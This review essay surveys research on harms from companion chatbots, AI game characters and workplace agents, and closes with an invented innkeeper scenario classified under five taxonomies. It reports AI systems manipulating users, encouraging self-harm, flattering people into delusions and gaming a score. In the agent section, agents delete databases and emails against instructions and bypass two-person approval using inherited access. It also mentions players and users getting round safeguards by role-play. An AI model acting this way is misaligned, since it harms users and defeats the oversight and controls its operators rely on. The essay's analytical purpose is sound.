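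| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 (9.4%) | Verbal abuse (658); biased opinions (314) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 (7.4%) | Substance abuse (468); self-harm and suicide (304) |
| Privacy violations | 424 (4.1%) | Watching users or using their data without consent, or seeming to |

Control means open pressure. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said they should because they wanted to spend more time with it. Manipulation is subtler, as when Replika asked a user to buy it a necklace but the user did not have enough of the app's coins. Infidelity covers messages in which the companion describes having feelings for, or sex with, someone else. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy would classify the resulting distress as diminished well-being, but it would not prompt a tester to check whether a chatbot talks about other lovers.

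Zhang and colleagues counted behaviour that could have had bad consequences even when nobody reported distress, so the counts don't measure how many people were harmed. They also don't show how often Replika behaves like this, because users chose which conversations to post. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT's release, so newer companions may behave differently.

GPT-4o classified all but 2,000 of the excerpts. The researchers had found harmful behaviour in 454 of those 2,000, or 23%, but the final figure for the whole collection was 10,371 excerpts, or 29%. The 2,000 were a random sample, so GPT-4o probably saw harm more readily than people did. At the human rate, the total would have been about 8,000. (The counts in the table add up to 10,314, slightly fewer than the reported total.)

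### Four roles in a harmful conversation

Zhang and colleagues also asked who had started the harmful behaviour and how directly Replika took part.

| | Replika takes part directly | Replika encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Replika starts it** | Perpetrator: it tells a user that they are a failure | Instigator: it brings up smoking and calls it cool |
| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: it offers to help a user who wants to drink too much | Enabler: it tells a user who plans to die tomorrow to do their best |

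The roles can help a developer choose a remedy. Unprovoked insults might be stopped by cleaning the training data and filtering the chatbot's output. The cheerful reply to a suicidal user contains no offensive words, so the software has to detect the danger in the user's message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system bears most responsibility when it is the perpetrator, and that its developers must answer for it. They base this judgement on the system's involvement, and an enabler's reply to a suicidal person can still do far more damage than an insult.

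The role can also be hard to establish from a screenshot, because the user decides where it begins and may leave out the message that started the exchange.

### From design traits to harms

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, start from the product's design. They drew on real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction to collect traits they found plausibly harmful. They analyse four traits in detail and 14 others in less detail. For each of the four, they draw arrows from a shared list of eight possible causes to the trait, and from the trait to a shared list of 11 harms.

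By one definition, a companion chatbot is harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion can therefore harm someone who would have been even lonelier without it, if a better design would have avoided the damage.

One of the four traits is "high attachment anxiety", meaning the companion acts like a needy or jealous partner. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married, because he was not with the chatbot. Knox and colleagues also cite De Freitas and colleagues, who found that popular companions commonly responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at what the user would miss.

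The proposed causes include:

- **Optimisation for engagement.** If a company tunes a chatbot to keep people talking, the chatbot may learn that guilt works.
- **Training data.** Novels and online forums are full of jealous lovers.
- **Users' own choices.** Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, has one called "possessive boyfriend". Offering it satisfies an immediate wish, but Knox and colleagues compare such design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants to quit.

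The arrows then lead to harms. A user may cancel an evening with friends to avoid a jealous scene, which reduces their autonomy and weakens their friendships. Constantly reassuring the chatbot may also exhaust the user. According to Knox and colleagues, this kind of isolation and dependence appears to have contributed to the suicide of a teenage boy in Florida who had been talking to a possessive Character.AI chatbot. For comparison, they describe a companion that tells its user to enjoy the evening and responds warmly when the user mentions other relationships.

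Knox and colleagues call these causal links speculative and present them as hypotheses to test. To test the link between the trait and the harm, a company could, for example, remove guilt-inducing farewells for a random half of its users and compare how much time each half spent with friends over the next three months. To test whether engagement targets produce the trait, the company would have to compare chatbots trained with and without those targets.

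Most messages from an anxiously attached companion would fit Zhang and colleagues' categories of control or manipulation. Other traits may never show up in a harmful message. For instance, a companion relationship has no natural end, and the company can discontinue the product. Rowe and colleagues found grief on Reddit caused by such discontinuation. Another trait is "unconditional amiability", which means the companion always likes the user. This may make ordinary disagreements with people harder to tolerate, and a developer could strengthen the trait by removing every hostile message from Replika.

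### Loneliness and dependence

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also cites research on longer use, in which people turned to a companion because they were lonely and then became more cut off from others.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomised trial that found neither benefit nor harm overall. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion quickly forms a habit. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial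 could easily have missed a small effect, and three weeks is short compared with the years some people spend with a companion.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this link with continued use, each standard deviation of extra intensity at the start was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, a very small difference. The researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being.

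Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link with well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it is unclear whether the chatbot replaced friends or filled an existing gap. Almost 63% of the original participants had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The researchers corrected only for differences they could measure.

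Even so, the survey covers the possibility that companions displace friends, which a collection of bad messages can't capture because every conversation could be kind and harmless on its own.

Interviews and diaries can show how dependence feels, though not how common it is. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants came to depend on a chatbot after confiding in it and receiving support. One was sad to be telling their troubles to an AI because it felt as if they had nobody else. Once people were used to a companion's affection, a change in its behaviour could also upset them.

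### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

In a delusional spiral, long conversations with a chatbot leave a person firmly convinced of something outlandish. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases. Reporters had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These links don't establish that chatbots caused the deaths, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

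*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people, many of them from a support group, who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, which a language model labelled using 28 codes. The model's agreement with human coders (a kappa of 0.566) was close to the agreement among the humans (0.613).

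More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, such as by flattering users and attaching great importance to their ideas. About 21% presented the chatbot as sentient. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people inclined to talk longer may have been more likely to become romantic. At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, so these risks are not limited to products sold as companions.

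The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The paper gives two figures for replies that encouraged violence against others, 17% and 33.3%, so that result is less certain. These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general, because everyone in the study had already reported harm.

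There is also evidence that chatbots can help people with mental illness. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms improved significantly more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The trial compared the chatbot with no immediate treatment, so it does not show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist.

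Newer tests try to reproduce the conditions in which harm occurs. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs don't represent well. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tests companion apps and general chatbots on identical conversations about a suicidal crisis, including the point when a person moves from thinking about suicide to planning it. Single-prompt benchmarks such as AILuminate would probably miss the dangers these two papers examine.

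### Risks that depend on how a game works

In *AI-Native Games*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 games and prototypes that would stop working, or become a different kind of game, without generative AI. They classified each by what the AI mainly does in the game and argued that safety tests should be based on this role as well as the underlying model.

| Mechanic | Games | Specific risk |
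|---|---|---|
| Finding things out, as in questioning a suspect | 17 | Invented facts become false clues or testimony |
| Continuing a story | 14 | None assigned |
| Persuading, deceiving or pleasing characters | 11 | Memory and personalisation lead to manipulation or pressure to stay attached |
| Judging whether a player's move succeeds | 6 | Players can't see why they failed, so rulings seem unfair |
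| Running a society of characters | 4 | Trouble comes from the way characters, memories and goals interact |
| Making images, objects or worlds | 1 | None assigned |

False clues in a detective game are a special case of hallucination, because suspects are allowed to lie. Suppose the butler was in the cellar at nine o'clock, but the game's hidden case file includes a scripted lie that he was in the library. The model is right to have him say "the library", but if it has him say "the kitchen", it has made a mistake that the player may waste an hour on. Xu and colleagues describe a general method for catching such mistakes, in which the game checks each line or event the model proposes against stored facts and rules before the player sees it.

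The same method can make judgements fairer. If a spell opens a door once and fails the next time, the player needs a reason that makes sense within the game, such as a magical lock. *Infinite Craft*, in which players combine concepts to make new ones, stores each result so that the same combination always produces the same thing. Companion apps seldom have a similar case file, because nobody has written down how they should reply to a lonely user.

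Xu and colleagues inferred risks from the games' designs and earlier research, and did not measure how often players were harmed. They assign no specific risk to a mechanic used in 15 of the 53 games, although they mention elsewhere that an invented quest can waste a player's time or block progress.

### Content ratings and missing safeguards

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies of non-player characters (NPCs), which no human player controls, run by language models. Only 20 of the studies involved systems meant for players. The rest covered related work such as research agents in Minecraft. The review identifies six barriers to commercial use: slow replies, output too variable for normal testing, cost, difficulty keeping multiplayer games consistent, content ratings, and weaker performance in languages other than English.

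Content ratings are the issue most relevant to harm. A rating normally covers material that can be inspected before release, but these characters' lines are generated during play. In one project, short personality descriptions could not cover every situation, and the GPT model filled the gaps with violence the developers had not intended. Players of the detective game *Vaudeville* deliberately made characters break their rules and shared their methods.

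In most of the studies, there was little protection against this. In 37 of the 42, developers relied on written instructions that told the model which role to play and what to avoid, but players can often get around such instructions. Only two of the studies included safeguards that operate during play.

Mian and colleagues found mainly hallucination and bias as safety concerns, followed by privacy, toxic language and rule-breaking by players. Their list did not include emotional dependence. Only 13 of the studies gave characters long-term memory, and the reviewers consider its absence the most critical unsolved problem. Long-term memory would make characters more believable, but also more like companions, with the same risks.

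### A villain's insult

Replika told some of its users, "You're worthless," which Zhang and colleagues classified as verbal abuse. A warlord in a fantasy game might say the same words to the player's captured character. A classifier that reads one message at a time has to give both messages the same label.

*Beyond Her* (2026) sorts role-playing companions by type, including a challenging or opposing character marked by provocation, criticism and dominance. It also sorts risky behaviour using OpenAI's moderation categories, which include harassment. A companion that plays a villain well is therefore more likely to produce lines that look like harassment than one that plays the part badly.

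Removing all such lines would ruin many stories. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that language models already play villains badly, even when the prompt gave the character's profile and the scene and told the model to perform as an expert actor.

Several pieces of information would help to decide whether the warlord's insult is harmful:

| Question | Suggests play | Suggests harm |
|---|---|---|
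| What did the player agree to? | A game with a cruel villain | A conversation with a supportive friend |
| Who is the target? | The captured character | The player, whose real job loss the villain mentions, or a real ethnic or religious group |
| How did the player respond? | With an insult in return | With a request to stop, which the villain ignored |
| Who is the player? | An adult who enjoys dark stories | A child, or someone who has mentioned suicide |
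| How long has it gone on? | One scene | Every evening for months |

*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to a role, turns some of this into written rules. A villain may be menacing, but its targets must stay within the fiction, and it may not express hatred that mirrors prejudice against real groups. If the player signals discomfort, the villain must immediately become milder or stop. The rules also discourage a generic lecture when a short pause in character would be enough. To apply the rules, a tester has to read the player's messages as well as the villain's.

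Some of Zhang and colleagues' categories already work this way. They identify sexual misconduct by whether users objected or asked Replika to stop. But their category of physical aggression also includes simulated violence, most of which took place in role-play. Some users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. The 825 excerpts in this category therefore probably mix frightening experiences with games that users enjoyed.

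But content can be harmful even in a fictional setting. One Replika user began a role-play by falling to the ground, and was shocked when the chatbot responded by describing a shooting and sexual violence. Knox and colleagues describe a user who got around a chatbot's suicide safeguards by presenting his plans as a story. One person in Moore and colleagues' study repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, then developed a ritual message to preserve its personality. The chatbot told the user that they had built a kind of consciousness.

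Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the labelling model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Two researchers still agreed with the model on only 82 of the 133 messages it marked as expressing violent thoughts. The researchers could use the surrounding conversation, but a company checking messages automatically may have less context.

Collecting more context would also require a game company to keep the kind of intimate records that privacy researchers worry about, covering a player's age, mental health and history with a character. A stop button requires no such records and works with any villain. But the player has to press it, and a person who has started to believe the insults may not.

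## AI agents at work

A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). A chatbot would have given him a list, and he would have had to place any order himself.

An agent can run code, move files, send messages and spend money, so it can do harm before anyone reads its output. The user may also not know what it has done. In one reported case, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that agents work with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what a user wants.

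### Four characteristics of agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system's actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
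- **Goal-directedness:** the system behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** the system makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Someone who writes a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries, opens the papers and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system does these steps itself when given a topic, which saves work but means the user no longer chooses the papers. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still have little agency in this sense, because it does only what its makers specified.

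The egg purchase depended mostly on the first two characteristics. The journalist had not said how to carry out the search, and nobody had to approve the payment. The purchase required very little planning, so a system can cause trouble without having all four characteristics to a high degree.

Chan and colleagues wrote when such products were new, so most of the harms they described were predictions. Some would build up from many small decisions, as when a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped to raise rents across the United States. Others concern power, because people might gradually hand control to the systems, or the few companies that build them might become too powerful. They also expected harms that nobody had yet identified, because systems find unforeseen ways to meet their targets. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a system trained to maximise its score left the course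 and kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

They add that calling a system an agent does not relieve people of responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and they think the people behind an AI agent can be held accountable in a similar way.

### How La Malfa and colleagues generated 8,356 scenarios

Chan and colleagues' list does not tell a hospital or a bank what might go wrong in a particular job. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to fill this gap in five steps:

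1. They expanded Weidinger and colleagues' three levels of testing. At the capability level, they separated the agents, their goals and their environment, such as the databases they use, and considered how these interact. A quality-control agent that is scored on the defects it detects might, for example, label every item defective. At the human level, they added five kinds of interaction, including how managers treat workers once AI sets the targets. Three experts reviewed the result.
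2. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The tasks came from 209 jobs in 20 industries.
3. They gave each task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a prompt that described the levels and asked for up to five risks. The model wrote 8,356 scenarios. It labelled each by severity and by whether the agent assisted a worker ("augmentation") or replaced one ("automation").
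4. They asked 45 workers in 10 of the jobs to rate scenarios from their own work, and had a Google model rate all of them.
5. They sorted the scenarios into Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI incidents, together with 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents under attack. They added categories for whatever did not fit, which produced 15 categories and 44 sub-categories.

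The workers gave the scenarios an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for their connection to the task. Everyone in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the workers produced 450 ratings of 100 scenarios, about 1% of the total. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as an evaluation of 450 scenarios. The Google model rated the scenarios higher for plausibility (4.81) and much lower for originality (1.80, compared with 2.96 from the workers).

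### Assisting a worker and replacing one

| Category | Scenarios | Share of total | Agent assists a worker | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Defective outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 57% | 35% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
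| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 32% | 91% |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 26% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 3.5% | 19% | 71% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 1% | 93% |
| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 0.4% | 12% | 92% |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | 0.4% | 3% | 84% |
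| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 38% | 50% |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The largest category, "erroneous actions", has a slightly misleading name. In 1,158 of its scenarios the agent misreads data, a situation or someone's intention, and in another 946 it gives bad advice. Together these make up 82% of the category, and a chatbot could make most of the same mistakes. Only 57 scenarios involve invented facts, and these fall under defective outputs.

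Capability erosion means that workers lose skills or stop exercising them. In 1,420 of the 1,782 scenarios, the skill affected is judgement, as workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that assistance is not inherently safe. They argue that it mainly puts workers at risk, while full automation mainly puts the organisation at risk through failed operations and lost money. They therefore recommend different safeguards for each, such as regular skill assessments for assisted workers and audit trails for automated tasks.

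### What the percentages describe

La Malfa and colleagues write that their percentages describe only their collection of scenarios and do not estimate how often these risks occur at work. This limitation appears near the end of the paper but deserves more prominence, because three of their four main findings depend on the percentages.

The model wrote about four scenarios per task, under a prompt that asked it to consider technical capability, human interaction and wider effects. Capability erosion appears 0.86 times per task on average, and 91% of those scenarios carry the human-interaction label. This result would be expected if a small model, prompted 2,078 times about how an agent might affect a worker, repeatedly produced scenarios about overreliance. Running the prompt again without naming these three levels, or with another model, would show how much of the 21.3% comes from the way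 the question was asked.

The contrast between assisting and replacing also follows partly from the definitions. An agent that only supports a worker can hardly displace that worker, which helps explain why 99% of the displacement scenarios involve automation. People can also only stop checking an agent's work if they are still involved in the task. Assistance accounts for 69% of the erroneous-action scenarios, which is only moderately above its share of about 57% across all scenarios.

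The workers' ratings can't solve this problem, since a plausible event may be very rare. Estimating a rate also requires a count of the actions that go well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has a count of this sort, from nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's own model classified each action separately, and the classifications don't record whether anyone was harmed.

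None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because La Malfa and colleagues added real incidents.

### Evidence that skills fade

Some studies have tested for capability erosion in people. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People asked for help more often when it cost less. Those who had asked did worse once help was unavailable, and their results with AI overstated what they could do alone. The researchers set the price of help, but participants chose whether to use it, so part of the difference may be that people who needed more help were more likely to ask.

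*Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they used the AI passively. They did not work significantly faster either.

These two studies are about learning. The best-known evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also did not find significantly fewer adenomas per procedure, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

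People can also gain skills from using AI. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) interviewed recruiters and found that some junior staff feared they could not do parts of their job without AI, but one participant was learning from the explanations ChatGPT gave with its complicated formulas.

None of this measures the decline in oversight, which accounts for about 80% of La Malfa and colleagues' capability erosion scenarios. Anthropic's records of its coding agent, Claude Code, come closer. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve every step. This could be better or worse supervision, depending on whether they interrupt in time.

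### Coverage of ten earlier classifications

La Malfa and colleagues also checked their 15 categories against ten earlier classifications, including Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, Hutiri and colleagues' taxonomy of speech generators, AIR 2024 and the MIT repository. Nine fully covered discriminatory outcomes and seven covered physical risks. Only two fully covered erroneous actions. None fully covered operational failures, which eight omitted entirely, or strategic failures, which seven omitted entirely. Only the MIT repository and a report by Hammond and colleagues on risks from multiple agents fully covered manipulation by an agent itself. The others treated deception as something people do with AI or left it out.

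The comparison checks older taxonomies only against the new one's categories, so they will look incomplete beside it. Some of the gaps are also deliberate. Hutiri and colleagues had no reason to include a failed business strategy in a list about synthetic voices, and Shelby and colleagues were classifying harm to people and society, not to a company's operations. Still, the comparison shows that an employer who relied on one of the older lists could overlook an agent that disrupts its work.

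In a separate test, 26 workers each classified five scenarios with three taxonomies: the new one, Li and colleagues', and the MIT repository's. They rated the new one slightly easier to use than Li and colleagues' (5.75 versus 5.46 on a seven-point scale). It won 54 of the 130 direct comparisons, lost 30 and tied 46. The paper reports a win rate of 64%, which excludes the ties.

A doctor said the new taxonomy clearly captured the danger to patients of a wrong prescription, whereas the MIT categories emphasised the technical failure. Of all classifications with the MIT taxonomy, 52% went into its single category for AI safety, failures and limitations, so La Malfa and colleagues left it out of the direct comparisons.

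This is modest evidence that employees prefer categories named after consequences they recognise. The new taxonomy had an advantage because all the scenarios came from workplaces and some came from the same kind of generator. The statistical test also treated 130 ratings from 26 people as independent, which makes the small difference look more certain than it is. A preference does not show that two workers would put the same case in the same category, and that consistency matters more to a company keeping a register of risks.

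### Twelve failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues derived 12 failure modes from recorded incidents. They searched the AIAAIC and AIID databases, checked 950 candidates against their sources, and kept 695 incidents in which something had gone wrong between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well, with kappa values between 0.74 and 0.93 across the modes.

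They also recorded autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the system led the work and the person only delegated, approved or observed. An incident can have several failure modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
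| | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
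| | No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Its behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
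| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 49 | 5 |

Many of these systems are not agents in the everyday sense. About 65% of the incidents involved systems with low autonomy, including companion chatbots and smart speakers. Wang and colleagues kept these cases as a baseline to see how the same failure changes when a system acts more autonomously.

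The clearest change is that people have less time to react. At PocketOS, a coding agent doing a routine task used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but could also delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent erased the company's main database and all the backups on the same storage. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

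Rules written into a prompt can also fail. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's live database although he had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues argue that such an instruction doesn't block an action, because the agent weighs it against other instructions. Even controls that do block actions can be bypassed. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

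Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that the way a company sets up an agent, as well as the underlying model, determines what people can see, stop and undo. The egg purchase is a good example, since a version of Operator that could only report prices could not have spent the money. But the researchers did not run the same model on the same task under different settings. Their high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists cover.

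All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, which suggests that companies can still use what they learned from chatbots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method partly explains this result, because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. A collection of only agent failures might have produced different modes.

### Where the accounts agree

Misunderstood instructions are prominent in all three accounts. Chan and colleagues list underspecification first, misinterpretation is La Malfa and colleagues' largest sub-category of erroneous actions, and boundary violation is Wang and colleagues' most common mode. An employer can reduce this risk without a better model, for instance by letting an agent prepare a payment but not send it.

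The two later papers also agree that having a person present is a weak safeguard. La Malfa and colleagues expect workers to stop checking, and Wang and colleagues found cases in which the agent skipped the check or finished before anyone could check. This agreement is not fully independent, because both papers cite Chan and colleagues and draw on public incident databases, and Hong Shen is an author of both Wang and colleagues' paper and the taxonomy that La Malfa and colleagues started from.

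*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) identifies 286 workplace cases among 1,256 incidents. It attributes about 83% of those that could be analysed to a mismatch between the system's traits and what workers wanted, such as an imaginative system where a lawyer needed a practical one. A language model judged from news reports whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch, so the figure is uncertain. Some mismatches may also be ordinary errors. For example, a legal tool that invents cases could be classed as too imaginative.

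The methods differ most on slow harms. Dependency of any kind appears in 54 of the 695 incidents, and only five of those involve high autonomy, whereas capability erosion makes up a fifth of the generated scenarios. Incident databases tend to miss gradual losses, and a language model can describe such losses whether or not they are happening. Neither method captures much of the shift in power that worried Chan and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the small share of societal risks in their results to asking about one task at a time.

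Wang and colleagues assign part of the blame to whoever configured the agent, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' comparison with employers. Workers may assign blame differently. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports research finding that human staff are more likely to blame AI "employees" for mistakes at work. Blaming the agent in the Kiro case would overlook whoever assigned it to the bug and whoever allowed it to inherit an engineer's access.

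## One set of events classified by five frameworks

Odile is an invented character, a talking innkeeper in an equally invented online fantasy game. Players speak to it through a microphone. Speech recognition software converts their words to text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads the reply aloud. Odile remembers earlier conversations and acts out stories in different voices. It can also copy a player's voice from a short recording. In the game's first year, six things go wrong:

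- A player from the north-east of England has to repeat nearly every request because Odile mishears her accent.
- In Odile's stories, every thief has a foreign accent.
- A father asks how much fever medicine to give his small daughter. Odile states twice the correct dose, he gives it to her, and she needs hospital treatment.
- A 15-year-old boy talks to Odile every night and drops his friends.
- An update wipes Odile's memory of the boy, and he grieves.
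- A player uploads a recording of a teammate and has Odile say humiliating things in her voice while the whole team listens.

A description of these events is enough to classify them under four of the frameworks, but Suresh and Guttag's also requires knowing how the studio built the game. Suppose that few of the recordings used to train the speech recognition came from the north-east, and that most of the language model's training text about thieves came from old adventure novels. Suppose also that the studio tuned Odile's replies to make sessions longer, because it took long sessions as a sign of enjoyment.

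The table applies each framework's definitions even where its authors set narrower limits on their subject. The Weidinger column uses the 2021 taxonomy.

| Event | Suresh and Guttag | Weidinger and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Hutiri and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard accent | Representation bias: the recordings include few speakers like her | Worse performance for some groups: the game works less well for her region | Increased labour: she has to repeat herself | Excluded from (erasure): the studio built the system without speech like hers | Minor annoyances: she complains about repeating herself |
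| Thieves' accents | Historical bias: the novels already had foreign villains | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination: the stories link foreigners with crime | Stereotyping: the stories give a whole group one trait | Excluded from (stereotyping): the voices reduce foreigners to one trait | Bias and unfairness, main category only: the model is biased but makes no decision about anyone |
| Wrong dose | Deployment bias: the father uses a game as a medical adviser | Material harm from false information: bad medical advice leads to an injury | Diminished health and well-being: the girl falls ill | Interacts with (deceived by): the father believes the answer. Suffers due to (bodily injury): the girl takes the dose | False facts: Odile states a wrong figure confidently |
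| Dropped friends | Measurement bias: session length is a poor proxy for enjoyment | Overreliance on human-like systems: he treats Odile as a friend | Diminished health and well-being: he becomes isolated | Interacts with (impacted by): no specific harm describes isolation | Addiction and over-reliance: the definition includes isolation |
| Grief after the update | No category: the studio deleted data from a model that still works | No category: the risks concern trusting a system, not losing it | Diminished health and well-being: he is distressed | Suffers due to (emotional harm): the loss hurts his feelings | Grief at losing a companion chatbot: an update erased the relationship |
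| Cloned voice | No category: a player deliberately misuses a working feature | Malicious uses, risk area only: none of its four risks is humiliation | Technology-facilitated violence: a player uses the game to harass someone | Subject of (impersonation): Odile speaks as her. Suffers due to (online abuse): the player humiliates her | Deepfakes: the fake audio humiliates a real person |

### Placements that careful readers could dispute

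Applying the frameworks' scopes more strictly would empty several cells. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on combining language with other forms, which could rule out the misheard accent, the thieves' accents and the cloned voice. Hutiri's taxonomy covers speech generators, but the mishearing is a fault in speech recognition. The table still lists it as "erasure" because Hutiri and colleagues expect that label to apply to people with speech impediments when a system does not work for them. They might also say that the wrong dose is not a harm specific to speech, since it would have been just as dangerous on a screen.

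In Rowe's taxonomy, the category for the misheard accent depends on what the player writes. If she complains only that Odile never understands her, "minor annoyances" fits. If she adds that players from other regions have no trouble, "demographic discrimination" applies too, although that category's definition mentions race, gender and age but not accents.

A single thief with a foreign accent would be unremarkable, so someone who had heard just one of Odile's stories would have no event to classify. Weidinger and colleagues call the pattern "distributional" stereotyping because it becomes visible only across many outputs. They give the similar example of a program whose fantasy stories have male villains but never female ones. The cause of the pattern is also debatable. If the studio used only British novels, the problem might be representation bias, and adding novels from other countries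 could help.

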